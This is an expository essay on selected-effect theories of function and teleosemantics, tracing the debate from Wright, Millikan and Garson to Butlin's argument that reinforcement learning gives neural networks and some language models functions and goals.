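# Selected-effect functions and teleosemantics in trained neural networks

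## How a history of selection gives a part a function

On an etiological theory of function, what a part is for depends on the causal history that explains why the part exists. Philosophers of biology have worked on such theories since the 1970s, mostly to make sense of statements like "the function of the heart is to pump blood" without assuming that anyone designed the heart. On the best-known version, a part's function is a selected-effect function, which is the effect for which natural selection favoured earlier parts of the same kind. That effect therefore helps explain why the part is there now. Teleosemantics is a family of theories that use these functions to explain what a state inside an animal represents. For instance, its defenders explain why a pattern of firing in a monkey's brain is about eagles in terms of what that pattern is for.

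The same ideas now bear on artificial neural networks, because nobody writes the inner parts of a network by hand. Training shapes them through many small adjustments, and researchers who examine trained networks report parts that detect curves or keep track of quotation marks. These researchers may be describing only what a part does, or they may mean that it is *for* detecting curves, in which case a part that stops detecting them has gone wrong rather than merely changed. Philosophers approach this question through a debate that began with organs such as hearts and kidneys. Some hold that training can give a part a function in the stronger sense, much as natural selection gave one to the heart. Others trace any such function to the people who built the network and chose what to train it on, and still others ignore history and consider only what the part contributes at present.

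### The puzzle and Wright's formula

"The heart is there to pump blood" sounds like an explanation of why people have hearts. Taken literally, it is odd, because a heart can pump only once it exists, and an explanation of why a thing exists normally cites what came before it. A can opener's purpose can explain why it exists, because somebody first imagined opening a can and made the tool for that reason. Anyone who thinks that hearts evolved cannot explain them this way, because nobody had pumping in mind beforehand.

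In 1973 the American philosopher Larry Wright proposed an analysis that fits on two lines. The function of X is Z if and only if:

- (a) X is there because it does Z, and
- (b) Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Clause (b) requires Z to be a real effect of X, and clause (a) separates functions from other effects. A heart both pumps and thumps, and both effects satisfy clause (b), but only pumping satisfies clause (a), since hearts are not there because of the noise they make. Wright wanted the formula to cover artefacts as well as organs, and even a creationist's biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* recounts that he therefore left the tense of "does" open, so that X may be there because of what it did, does or will do. Twenty years later, Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, treated Wright's article as the turning point in the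 debate and most later work as refinement of its idea.

Wright's formula needed refining. In *Wright on functions*, Christopher Boorse (1976) described a scientist who builds a laser and feeds it chlorine through a rubber hose. The scientist notices a break in the hose but breathes in the escaping gas and passes out before mending it. The leak is a consequence of the break, so clause (b) holds. Clause (a) holds too, because the break is still there only because it leaks gas; otherwise the scientist would have stayed conscious and fixed it. The formula therefore implies that the function of the break is to release chlorine, which nobody believes. Wright later conceded a similar case, in which a man takes hold of an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go. The grip lets the current through and the current keeps the grip in place, but carrying electricity is not a function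 of the grip. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wright amended the formula to require that the effect be a "virtue", which in evolved organisms means an adaptive effect.

The formula also has trouble with broken parts. Clause (b) requires that Z actually result from X, and a heart too diseased to pump doesn't meet this requirement. Read strictly, the formula doesn't give such a heart the function of pumping, so the heart can't count as malfunctioning. The philosopher Ruth Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) identifies a further difficulty with the word "because". Wright had denied that "X is there because it does Z" just means "X is there because things like X did Z in the past". Millikan objected that a present fact about what X does would then have to bring about X's presence, and that Wright never explained how it could.

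### Copying and selection

Millikan and Karen Neander, another philosopher, each worked out a repair in the 1980s. Both make the "because" an ordinary historical one. What explains the presence of this heart is what *earlier* hearts did, and nothing has to reach back in time. (Millikan would not have liked to hear this described as a refinement of Wright. She wrote that her analysis and his had no overlap at all.)

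Roughly, under Millikan's definition, an item has F as its proper function, meaning what it is supposed to do, if it originated as a copy of earlier items that performed F, if they performed F partly because of properties it inherited from them, and if it exists because they performed F. The definition also covers derived proper functions, which an item gets from the function of whatever produced it.

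This account depends on copying, which Millikan defines at length early in her 1984 book, *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*. One thing is a reproduction of another when the two share some character and are causally linked so that a difference in the original would have shown up in the copy. A photocopy qualifies because a different letter on the original would have produced a different letter on the copy. Things that descend from a common model by such copying form what she called a reproductively established family. Genes form such families, and so do the spoken instances of a word, since each speaker picks the word up from earlier speakers.

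Hearts are less simple because they do not copy one another. If a surgeon alters a woman's heart, a daughter she has later will still grow an ordinary one. The mother passes on genes, and one function of those genes is to build hearts. Millikan therefore put hearts in a *higher-order* family, made up of similar items that members of a copied family have the function of producing. Malformed hearts also belong to this family if they were produced in roughly the usual way and resemble normal hearts to some degree.

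Even copying is not enough to give a part a function. In the later essay *Biofunctions*, Millikan points out that "its ancestors' effects helped the lineage to continue" is true of every stage in any cycle that keeps itself going. Rain fills the lakes, the lakes feed the clouds, and each round of clouds helps produce the next. To rule out such cycles, she requires a correlation between the trait and the effect. In some set of items, those with the trait must have produced the effect more than those without it, and this difference must help explain why the lineage survived. Some items must therefore have lacked the trait, and the trait must have been selected over these alternatives because of its effect.

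The break in Boorse's hose no longer counts as having a function. It is a single accident that happens to prevent its own repair. It was not copied from earlier breaks, and it did not replace rival breaks that released no chlorine. The electrified grip is ruled out for the same reason.

Neander's definition is similar but stays close to biology. The proper function of a part of an organism is to do what parts of that type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused natural selection to favour the genotype behind the part. Inclusive fitness covers an organism's own survival and reproduction as well as its help to relatives. Neander and Millikan disagreed about what such a definition defines. Millikan offered hers as a theoretical definition, like "gold is the element with atomic number 79". It is meant to capture what underlies our talk of functions,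 whatever speakers have in mind, so it does not matter that William Harvey knew nothing of natural selection when he worked out what the heart does. Neander thought it was a mistake to give up on conceptual analysis, and in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) she set out to analyse the concept of function that biologists use.

This difference in method matters for anything that is not an organism. Taken literally, Neander's definition gives no function to a thing without a genotype. Millikan meant hers from the start to cover words, customs, tools and learned behaviour as well as kidneys, and it applies to any new case whose history has the right form. Justin Garson, who also defends selected effects, loosens the requirement further. His generalized selected-effects theory requires only that a thing outlast its rivals in a population, not that it be copied.

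Philosophers also disagree about whether a function requires competition. In *Etiological Theories of Function*, David Buller (1998) noticed that etiological theorists had been moving between two theories without saying so. On the strong theory, there must have been selection for the trait, which requires heritable variation and rivals that did worse in a shared environment. The environment must be shared because otherwise it could explain the difference in success, just as one person might lift a chair and another fail only because the second chair is bolted to the floor. On the weak theory, the trait need only be hereditary and have contributed to the ancestors' fitness, even if no variant ever arose. Buller's test case is a trait that helps produce sperm or eggs and for which, by chance, no mutation ever produced an alternative. This trait has a function on the weak theory but not on the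 strong one. Buller prefers the weak theory, and it does seem perverse to call a process essential to reproduction functionless because nothing ever competed with it. Still, most writers in this field have selection in mind, and they usually use "selected-effect function" in the strong theory's sense.

### How a past effect explains a present part

Garson's standard example is the zebra. On the leading hypothesis, zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies; tsetse flies, for example, avoid landing on striped surfaces. Here again, an effect of stripes seems to explain the stripes themselves. Garson resolves the puzzle by placing the effect in earlier zebras, before the present stripes existed. In the past, some zebras had stripes and some did not. Stripes kept flies off the zebras that had them, those zebras left more offspring, and the offspring inherited stripes.

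Some invented numbers show how much of the present such a history can account for. Suppose that one zebra in ten is striped, that foals take after their parents, and that striped zebras leave 10 per cent more surviving foals because fewer flies bite them. The ratio of striped to plain zebras then grows by a factor of 1.1 in each generation. If it starts at 1 to 9, after *t* generations it is

$$r_t = \tfrac{1}{9} \times 1.1^{\,t}$$

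After fifty generations, the ratio of striped to unstriped zebras is about 13 to 1, or 93 per cent striped. Without the effect on flies, the ratio would stay at 1 to 9, barring chance. So the fact that stripes deterred flies is part of the causal explanation for why striped zebras are so common. It is only one part, as Garson says, and mutation and the development of the coat are others.

A history of selection can give a trait a function even if most members of the population lack the trait. In the ruff, a wading bird, about 1 per cent of males mimic females. Selection keeps this form rare because the mimicry is an advantage only while few males do it. The unusual features of these males still have functions, and the history of selection explains why such males exist at all.

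Philosophers dispute whether selection also explains why one particular animal has its trait. Mohan Matthen, in *Millikan's Historical Kinds*, illustrates the problem, which comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober, with tigers. Suppose that plain tigers once starved because prey saw them coming, so that nearly all tigers are now striped. Selection explains why most tigers are striped, but Sober denies that it explains why a particular tiger, Benji, is striped. Benji has stripes because his parents had them and passed on the genes, and the deaths of unrelated plain tigers had nothing to do with it. Robert Cummins, the best-known critic of the etiological approach, had similarly argued that the genetic programme explains a trait's presence in an organism and that the trait's useful effects do not. Millikan replies that nothing has a single cause, and that if stripes ever saved the life of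 one of Benji's ancestors, Benji would not exist without that effect. This explains why Benji exists, but Sober asked why Benji is striped and not plain. The claim that selection explains why a trait is common in a population is safer, and it is all that Garson requires of the theory.

### Malfunction

Philosophers also want a theory of function to allow for things that fail to perform their functions. A can opener that opens no cans is still a can opener, and a deaf ear is still for hearing. People often call functions "normative" for this reason, but the word is misleading. Millikan uses it to mean only that there is a standard from which a thing can depart, and in that sense an average is also a norm. This does not imply that departing from the standard is bad or that anyone ought to do anything about it.

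On an etiological theory, a part can have a function it is currently unable to perform, because its function depends on its history rather than its present condition. A heart too damaged to pump still has the function of pumping, because it descends from hearts whose pumping kept their owners alive.

Millikan argues against defining malfunction without history, as a part's failure to do what parts of its type usually do. Perhaps most mating displays attract no mate, but attracting mates is still their function. Appealing to what a part does "under normal conditions" requires saying what makes conditions normal, and that depends on history too. For mice, the relevant conditions are those in which the behaviour of past mice helped them to survive. If the normal conditions were instead the average ones, throwing every mouse except one into outer space would make a vacuum normal for mice, and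 exploding would presumably count as the remaining mouse's normal behaviour.

If stray molecules came together by accident into an exact double of a living person, then on Millikan's theory the double's heart would have no function, because it would have no ancestors. Nothing in the double could malfunction either. Many philosophers find this hard to accept. Millikan compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which resembles gold but isn't gold.

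Paul Sheldon Davies objected on more technical grounds that historical theories do not account for malfunction. If something is a heart only because it has the capacity that selection favoured, then a lump of muscle without that capacity is not a heart, so it has no function of pumping and cannot fail at it. Sullivan-Bissett (2016), in *Malfunction defended*, accepts that the theories need some adjustment to meet this objection. The natural solution is to classify parts by descent first. Neander and the philosopher Alex Rosenberg proposed tracing a part's lineage and dividing it at the points where selection for a given effect began or stopped. A defective heart then falls in the same segment of the lineage as sound ones. The proposal also explains why a penguin's flippers are not defective even though they cannot fly. They descend from wings for flying, but selection for flight ended long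 ago.

### Side effects and causal roles

Hearts pump, thump and take up room in the chest. On the etiological theory, only the effects that helped hearts to persist are functions, and the rest are side effects. The theory separates the two even when counting offspring can't. Buller's example is the polar bear's coat, which is both warm and heavy. The bears with warm coats were the same bears as those with heavy coats, so both groups had the same number of cubs. But the warmth kept bears alive and the weight did not. In Sober's terms, there was selection *for* warm coats and merely selection *of* heavy ones. This distinction is causal, so it can't be determined just from which traits spread.

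A part's causal-role function, unlike its selected-effect function, does not depend on its history. *Functional analysis* (Cummins, 1975) describes it as the part's contribution to some capacity of a larger system. To identify it, one picks a capacity that needs explaining, breaks it down into simpler capacities of the parts, and shows how these add up. The heart's causal-role function is to pump in an account of how the body moves oxygen around, but to make a noise in an account of how a doctor diagnoses a leaky valve by ear. Someone therefore has to choose the system and the capacity. Millikan gives the example of a washing machine, which can be analysed as a thing that cleans clothes or as a thing that rattles the dishes in the cupboard, with nothing in the machine itself to determine which.

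Causal-role functions do not allow for malfunction. In the water cycle, clouds have the causal-role function of producing rain. A cloud that produces none has different dispositions from other clouds, but it has not malfunctioned. Garson makes the same point with a crushed kneecap. In this sense of "function", the kneecap has changed in what it can do but has not failed at anything.

A selected-effect function helps to answer why a part is there, while a causal-role function helps to answer how a system works. Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, connected the two by identifying a trait's proper functions with the causal roles it played in the fitness of its bearers' ancestors. Buller adds that even the strong theory needs causal-role analysis, because we can't tell whether the polar bear's coat was selected for its warmth or its weight without first working out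 what each contributed to survival. A part's past causal role, together with its consequences for copying, gives the part its present proper function. When a researcher removes part of a neural network and finds that the network can no longer tell cats from dogs, the experiment reveals a present causal role. Saying that the part is *for* telling cats from dogs adds a claim about either its history or its makers.

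### Teleosemantics

A representation's content is the way it portrays the world as being. A representation must be able to be wrong, and information alone can't explain how that is possible. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age because they vary with it, and in the same way a brain state might be about cats because cats cause it. But other things cause it too. Someone who glimpses a crumpled sheet of paper blowing down the street may take it for a cat. If the state were about whatever causes it, it would be about cats or windblown paper, so it would be correct in this case and could never be mistaken. In teleosemantics, the standard of correctness comes from functions, because a part can have a function and fail to perform it.

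Some neurons early in the visual system fire when an edge, a boundary between light and dark, crosses a certain patch of the visual field. Gaetano Kanizsa drew a figure in which three black discs, each with a wedge missing, sit at the corners of an invisible triangle. People see a bright white triangle, though the paper is uniformly white along most of each side. Experimenters have found neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys that respond to such illusory contours much as they do to real ones. Because the firing correlates with both, a theory based on information alone would imply that the neuron correctly signals "edge or Kanizsa figure". According to teleosemantics, the neuron is *for* signalling edges, because its predecessors helped animals find their way among objects by signalling real edges. Its content is therefore that an edge is present, which is false of the illusory sides in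 Kanizsa's figure.

David Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, follows Millikan in separating the producer of a signal from its consumer. If a consumer responds to a signal with behaviour whose function is to achieve some end, the signal represents the condition under which the behaviour achieves that end. Vervet monkeys, for example, have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and look up when they hear the eagle call. The call means "eagle" because looking up helps them survive when there is an eagle. For an edge detector, the consumer is a further part of the visual system, which uses the signal to piece together whole objects. A signal's meaning doesn't depend on how often it is right. If monkeys gave the eagle call at every passing cloud, they would nearly always be wrong, but the call would still mean "eagle", because looking up at clouds has never helped monkeys survive.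 It is less clear how precisely this rule fixes content, and philosophers have argued for decades over whether a frog's brain represents flies or just small dark moving things.

The functions in this recipe must not depend on anyone's thoughts. If a state had its content because of its function, and its function because somebody intended it, we would only have explained one contentful state by another. Garson therefore insists that functions be facts about history that hold whatever anyone believes or wants. This condition is easy to meet for vervets.

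### What happens when a network trains

A neural network takes in numbers that represent the pixels of a picture or the words of a text, and passes them through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its own set of adjustable numbers, called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum to get its activation. Large language models have many billions of weights. Here, "component" means any part or feature that might have a function: a weight, a neuron, a direction in activation space (a pattern of activity spread over many neurons), or a circuit (a group of connected parts that carry out a computation together).

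Training starts from roughly random weights. The designers choose a loss, a number computed from the network's outputs that is low when the outputs are good by some measure. For a model that predicts text, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the word that came next. A probability of one quarter gives a loss of about 1.39, and one half gives about 0.69.

Gradient descent is the procedure that brings the loss down. For each weight, an algorithm called backpropagation works out how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight alone went up slightly. The procedure then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

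$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here *L* is the loss, the fraction is its slope with respect to the weight *w*, and *η* is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. If a weight is 0.50, the slope is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. The computer updates all the weights at once, then takes a fresh batch of examples and repeats the step, often hundreds of thousands of times. The plain version uses one network throughout, and each step overwrites its old weights.

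Kinds of training differ in where the loss comes from. In supervised learning, every example comes with a right answer, such as the label "cat" for a photograph, and the loss measures how far the output is from that answer. In reinforcement learning, where there may be no right answer to copy, the network produces an action or a piece of text and receives a reward for it. The training step then makes highly rewarded outputs more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely.

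Language models are usually trained in two stages. Pre-training, which has been the longer stage for most of their history, consists of predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. It works like supervised learning, except that the text supplies the answers, so nobody has to write labels. Post-training then adjusts the model using examples of someone following instructions well, people's preferences between pairs of answers, or rewards for solving problems correctly. Both stages change the same weights, so a component that formed during pre-training may keep changing, or stay as it was, under a quite different loss in post-training.

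## The case that training gives network parts functions of their own

If training gives functions to the parts of a network, then functions can arise within the lifetime of a single system, without a line of ancestors. Philosophers accepted this about animals well before anyone applied it to machines. The psychologist B. F. Skinner likened learning to natural selection in the 1950s. According to Garson's *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* (2012), William Wimsatt, Millikan, Papineau and Godfrey-Smith suggested in later decades that some kinds of learning create new functions.

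Their usual example is trial and error. A pigeon is in a box with a button that releases food. At first it scratches the floor, does other things, and occasionally pecks the button by chance. Over time it pecks the button more and does the other things less. Pigeons did not evolve to peck buttons, but this one does it because pecking has brought food.

Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, grants that the pigeon's learning may well be a selection process but argues that much other learning is not. Papineau had suggested that a child learns the word "blue" because adults approve when the child says it of blue things. Kingsbury replies that children learn words well without such approval, so approval can't explain their learning. A network in training is more like the pigeon than the child in this respect, because feedback from the loss drives the changes to its weights.

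Millikan thought of each new peck by the pigeon as a copy of earlier pecks. It seems at least as natural to say that the pigeon has several dispositions and that reward strengthens one of them over the others. On that description nothing is copied, so the traditional theory, which requires copying, does not give even the pigeon's habit a function from its own history.

### Retention without copying

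Garson (2016) responds in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* by dropping the requirement that things reproduce to have functions. On this theory, a trait's function is whatever it did that caused it to be copied more than its rivals in a population, or to last longer than they did. Garson calls the second possibility differential retention. Anything that has a function on the traditional theory keeps it on this one, and some things that never reproduce have functions too.

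His main case is the synapse, the junction through which one neuron affects another. In a newborn rat, several motor neurons connect to each muscle fibre. Two weeks later only one does, because the junctions compete and the losers withdraw. A better-known example comes from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's experiments on kittens in the 1960s. In a normal cat, about 80 per cent of the cells in the visual cortex respond to both eyes. After Hubel and Wiesel deprived newborn kittens of sight in one eye for their first few months, most of the cells responded only to the other eye, even once the kittens could use both eyes again.

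Kittens that spent their first months in complete darkness, and so used neither eye, kept roughly the normal proportion of two-eyed cells. Hubel and Wiesel inferred that the covered eye's connections had not simply withered from disuse, but had been driven out by the synapses serving the open eye. Other researchers later supplied extra amounts of a growth substance that synapses need, and the usual division of the cortex between the two eyes failed to develop. This suggests that the synapses compete for that substance. On Garson's theory, a surviving synapse acquires a new function, which is to do whatever caused it to survive. In the kitten, that function is to carry visual information to the rest of the brain.

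Garson defends the theory with an argument from parity. Philosophers usually accept the traditional theory because it distinguishes functions from lucky accidents, explains why a part exists and allows for malfunction. Garson's theory does all three for the kitten's synapse. The synapse carries visual information and takes up room, but only carrying information helped it outlast its rivals, and this explains why it is still there. If a disease later stops it from passing signals, it will be malfunctioning, because it will still have the history that gave it its function. None of this involves copying, so anyone who accepts the traditional theory for these reasons has no good reason to insist on copying.

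The argument depends on the reader's reasons for accepting the traditional theory, as Garson concedes, but not on how closely a synapse resembles a zebra. Someone who thinks that biologists simply mean "it evolved by natural selection" when they call a trait functional could accept every step of the argument about synapses and still deny that synapses have functions.

Millikan can reach a similar result in another way. The brain's general capacity to prune synapses presumably evolved because it helped animals adapt to their surroundings. A particular pattern of surviving synapses could then get a derived proper function from that capacity. Garson objects that it is often unclear which mechanism a part would derive its function from. For example, people who read English have a small brain region that responds to strings of letters that follow English spelling rules. Writing is too recent for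 natural selection to have produced a region for it. The region might derive its function from a mechanism for recognising shapes, communicating or tracking correlations of any kind. Garson's own theory avoids this choice because the region's function can come from the competition that formed it. The same choice arises for networks, where a derived function might come from the training procedure or from the people who set it up.

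Garson presents his theory as an account of biological function and does not mind if it fails to cover artefacts. He also does not think that every useful change in a brain creates a function. Under Hebb's rule, a connection grows stronger when one neuron repeatedly makes another fire. Garson holds that this alone creates no new function, because the strengthened connection need not have beaten any rival. He also requires the rivals to form a population, partly to avoid giving functions to hard rocks that outlast soft ones on a beach. A defender of functions in networks must therefore either find rivals among the weights or circuits, or argue that some other kind of feedback is enough.

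The parity argument applies to networks more easily than the definition does. If a network has a curve detector because detecting curves lowered the loss, then an effect of the detector explains its presence. That history also distinguishes this effect from others that made no difference to the loss, and it doesn't change if the detector later breaks. Nothing in this reasoning refers to organisms, and it doesn't seem to matter whether the component is made of cells.

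### Shea's list of stabilising processes

The philosopher Nicholas Shea offers a way to include learning without fitting it under a general definition of selection. Wright's formula gave a function to the break in Boorse's gas hose, and it also gives one to a small rock in a stream that stays put because it holds a larger rock in place above it. Shea (2018), in *Functions for Representation*, suspects that any single formula will let in cases like these. He therefore lists the processes that count. On his definition, an output is a stabilised function of a system if producing it has been systematically stabilised in one of three ways:

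- It contributed directly to the evolutionary success of systems that produce it.
- It contributed, through learning, to the system's disposition to produce it.
- The system is an organism, and the output contributed directly to its persistence.

Shea chooses these processes because, in nature, they tend to occur in systems that achieve the outcome robustly, from different starting points and under different conditions, and that do so through inner states that track relevant features of the world. He thinks this combination accounts for when it is useful to explain behaviour by means of representations.

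One of Shea's examples is a person in a laboratory who learns to press the F key for one picture and the J key for another, earning points that are later exchanged for money. The points explain why the person now has the habit. Shea says that explaining the habit does not require explaining why points reinforce anyone's behaviour. If that is right, we can likewise explain why a network has a component by showing that the component lowered the loss, without explaining why anyone wanted the loss lowered.

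The definition also allows for learning from mistakes. Near misses and penalties can both help establish a disposition. For example, a rat in a water maze learns to reach a submerged platform because swimming is unpleasant. This helps the case for networks, since much of their training consists of correcting wrong answers.

On this account, a function can also have a very short history. Shea imagines machines and monkeys that form by chance. Like Millikan, he denies that they have functions at that moment. But once such a monkey has reached for grapes, eaten them and learned from the result, reaching for grapes is one of its functions. Similarly, a newly initialised network has random weights and no history of learning, but it gets one as soon as training begins.

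Shea's definition assigns stabilised functions to the outputs of whole systems, so it would give a classifier the function of labelling pictures without giving any function to the parts inside it. In a reply to reviewers, Shea discusses a rat that works out a route to food, and he says that feedback reinforced "the whole system of computation-plus-behaviour". This brings his account closer to the claim that components have functions, because it makes feedback part of the reason the inner steps exist, but a defender of that claim would still have to say what each step contributed.

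Shea treats deliberate design separately. Engineers could build a robot that finds a power source and uses the energy to blow itself up, though feedback could never have stabilised that behaviour. He accepts that the robot has this task, but sets such cases aside when explaining where representation comes from, because they depend on what the designer thinks. In Shea's scheme, a trained network can have a task both by design and through training, so training can give a classifier functions even if somebody also intended it to classify.

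### Five elements in a species and a classifier

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, applies these ideas to artificial networks. He holds that natural selection and learning from feedback share five elements. Both involve an environment and an entity with features that can persist or change. The entity receives inputs from the environment and produces outputs that affect it. The entity's features determine which outputs follow which inputs, and feedback from the environment determines which features persist.

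The table matches these elements to the zebras whose stripes deter flies and then to AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that Butlin uses as an example.

| Element | Zebras | AlexNet in training |
|---|---|---|
| Entity with features that can change | The population, with its striped and plain coats | The network, with its weights |
| Environment | The grassland and its biting flies | The labelled pictures and the program that presents them |
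| Input | The conditions that each generation faces | A picture |
| Output | The effects of the coats, such as keeping flies away | A probability for each of 1,000 categories |
| Feedback | The number of surviving foals | The correct label, and the loss computed from it |

Suppose AlexNet has barely begun training and receives a picture of a panda. It spreads its probabilities almost evenly, so "panda" gets about one in a thousand. If the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, it is about 6.9. Gradient descent then changes the weights slightly. After many pictures, some pattern of activation comes to correlate with pandas. When this pattern leads to a high probability for "panda", say nine in ten, the loss is about 0.1. Training therefore tends to preserve the weights that connect the pattern to that answer.

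On Butlin's account, the function of a stabilised feature is to produce the effect that caused it to be stabilised. The function of the "panda" pattern is, roughly, to make the network answer "panda" when the picture shows one. Any other effects, such as slightly raising the probability of "polar bear", are side effects if they played no part in stabilising the pattern. If someone later damages the weights so that the pattern no longer leads to "panda", the pattern fails to perform its function.

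The match is imperfect in places, as Butlin acknowledges for learning in general. A zebra's stripes change how flies behave, but AlexNet's answers don't change the pictures it classifies. Their only relevant effect is on the feedback. People also supplied the labels used to train AlexNet, whereas the evolution of stripes involved no labels.

A defender can answer this second point with Garson's remark about selection that works through minds. In sexual selection, the preferences of one sex can determine which traits spread in the other. Yet Garson maintains that the function of such a trait depends on its history, not on what anyone now thinks or values. Peahens' tastes may explain why peacocks have long tails, but the tail's function is no more a matter of opinion than the heart's. By the same reasoning, the people who chose AlexNet's loss helped bring about the network's history, and that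 history gave the "panda" pattern its function, even if they never knew the pattern existed.

Butlin gives a further reason for confidence, which is that learning itself has a function because, he says, the capacity to learn comes from natural selection or design in every real case. For brains, this supports the idea that functions ultimately come from natural selection. But a network's capacity to learn comes from engineers, so a critic could argue that the functions of its parts come from them too.

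### From the functions of parts to the goals of a system

Butlin thinks that certain kinds of training go beyond functions and give a whole system goals. A heart, by contrast, has a function but no goals. He equates having goals in this sense with being an agent, but he means a very basic kind of agency that does not require plans, emotions or a goal that the system has in mind.

Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that a system acts when learning has connected an inner state to a behaviour because that state correlates with something in the environment. For example, a bird learns to peck at red pellets because a state of its visual system correlates with their presence and pecking at them is rewarded. The image classifier AlexNet also meets this condition. Its "panda" pattern correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connected the pattern to the answer "panda"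 for that reason. Butlin finds it implausible that an image classifier is an agent, so he adds a condition about instrumental value, which is the value an output has because of what it makes possible later.

On his view, an entity is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. The two requirements for this sensitivity are that information about how outputs affect later inputs influences the process, and that the process functions to promote a specific form of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

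AlexNet fails this condition because its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. Its training also supplies the right answer for each picture, so it never has to learn what a series of answers would lead to. Butlin contrasts it with DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games at a human level. DQN received the screen's pixels and changes in the score, and it chose among the moves available to a human player. Its moves affected what appeared on the screen next. Its training did not supply the right move, and a move that did not raise the score immediately might still be necessary for a high score later.

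DQN handled such delays by estimating a quantity called Q(*s*, *a*), the total future reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. After each move, the training procedure compared the old estimate with what had just happened. The difference is the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta = R + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Here *R* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the new state, and *a′* is the action with the highest estimated value in that state. The discount factor *γ* makes later rewards count less. The procedure then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new one.

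In an example game, the player has two choices at the start. Grabbing a coin earns 2 points and ends the game. Opening a door earns nothing but leads to a second room, where picking up a treasure earns 10 points and ends the game. All the estimates begin at 0, *γ* is 0.9, and each update adds half the error to the old estimate.

The first time the system opens the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so the estimate for opening the door stays at 0. It then picks up the treasure, with an error of 10, and the estimate for that action rises to 5. The second time it opens the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the estimate for opening the door rises to 2.25, which is already more than the coin is worth. With further play the estimate approaches 9, and the system comes to prefer the door even though opening it has never earned a point directly.

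Butlin has this kind of history in mind when he speaks of goals. The system opens the door because doing so contributed to reward later in the episode. A part's function explains why that part is there, whereas a goal explains the whole system's outputs by what they tend to achieve over a series of steps. A system with goals will also have parts with functions, but AlexNet shows that a system can have parts with functions without having goals. Whether a system with a goal in this sense represents reward, or seeks it under new conditions, has to be tested by experiment.

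The condition is less demanding than the formula may suggest. In Monte Carlo control, another form of reinforcement learning, the system plays whole episodes, records the total reward that followed each action and comes to favour actions with higher average totals. It does not learn which state an action leads to. Butlin still counts it as an agent, because the effects of its actions on later states influence what it learns. He excludes most systems that learn which of several slot machines pays best, because although they also learn from reward, pulling one lever does not change the situation they face next.

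### Mimics and frozen networks

Engineers could record what an expert game-playing system does in every state and then train a second network, by supervised learning, to give the same responses. The two systems might behave identically, but Butlin holds that only the first is an agent. The second network's training compared its outputs with correct answers and never responded to their consequences. Instrumental value helps explain the second network's behaviour only because it helps explain where the training data came from.

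It isn't clear that a theorist of selected effects should agree. Millikan's test for copying is whether a difference in the original would have produced a corresponding difference in the copy, and the mimic's moves seem to pass it. The expert's moves survived because they led to reward, and the mimic has its moves because the expert had them. This looks much like how a daughter's heart gets its function from earlier hearts.

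However, this argument may prove too much. People write most text to get something done, so a network that learned to imitate text might inherit their purposes in the same way. Butlin avoids that result by requiring the system's own learning to be sensitive to instrumental value. The drawback is that two networks with exactly the same weights could then differ in whether they have goals.

Butlin also holds that a network can remain an agent after training stops. Engineers often fix a network's weights once it performs well enough, after which it can no longer learn. He prefers to identify agents by what explains their outputs, whereas a view that identifies them by their capacity to learn would imply that the network stops being an agent once its weights are fixed. A frozen DQN still opens the door because of what followed when earlier versions of it did so, and it therefore remains an agent.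 For the same reason, a system becomes an agent gradually during training, as learning comes to explain more of what it does.

### Language models trained on long tasks

In 2022, Butlin concluded that foundation models, by which he meant large language models trained only to predict text, are not agents. During pre-training, the model's prediction of one word does not affect the text it receives next, and the text always contains the right answer. AlexNet's training was similar in both respects. Using the model later to write long passages, with each new word added to the input for the next, does not make it an agent, because its training never included tasks in which its outputs affected its inputs and the whole sequence was evaluated.

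That verdict still holds for models that have only been pre-trained, but not for the leading models of 2025 and 2026, whose developers add reinforcement learning on tasks that take many steps. In a typical task, the model receives a software project with a bug. It reads and edits files, runs tests and reads the results, perhaps over hundreds of steps, and earns a reward if the tests pass at the end. Each command can change what the model sees next, and an early step may matter only because of what it makes possible much later.

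One common training method has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the average. If one attempt in four succeeds, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the steps of the successful attempt more likely, with a strength of 0.75, and those of each failed attempt less likely, with a strength of 0.25. Like Monte Carlo control, this method does not require working out which step had which effect, but it still favours steps according to the reward that followed them, through their effects on later states. Models trained this way are agents and have goals by Butlin's own criterion, and they keep those goals when their developers freeze the weights for release.

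A chatbot whose reinforcement learning rewards single replies is an intermediate case. If the whole reply counts as one output, the training is like choosing a slot machine. If each word counts as an output, earlier words affect later inputs and the reply is an episode. Sorbonne Université's course slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* summarise Butlin's newer verdicts. He counts such chatbots as agents, with qualifications, because their training makes them sensitive to instrumental value at the level of individual tokens. He treats chatbots without this training as borderline cases, and some systems that combine a language model with memory and self-evaluation as clear agents. How one counts outputs matters less when the model is trained on long tasks, because it then acts on files and programs as well as on its own text.

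The conclusion does not extend to everything a language model does. Pre-training may explain why a model puts its verbs in the right place, while reinforcement learning explains why it runs the tests before editing a file. Only the second kind of behaviour exists because of its consequences over an episode. Developers also train smaller models by supervised learning on larger models' transcripts. If the larger model learned through reinforcement and the smaller one only imitates it, the smaller one is a mimic in Butlin's sense, not an agent, however well it does the same work.

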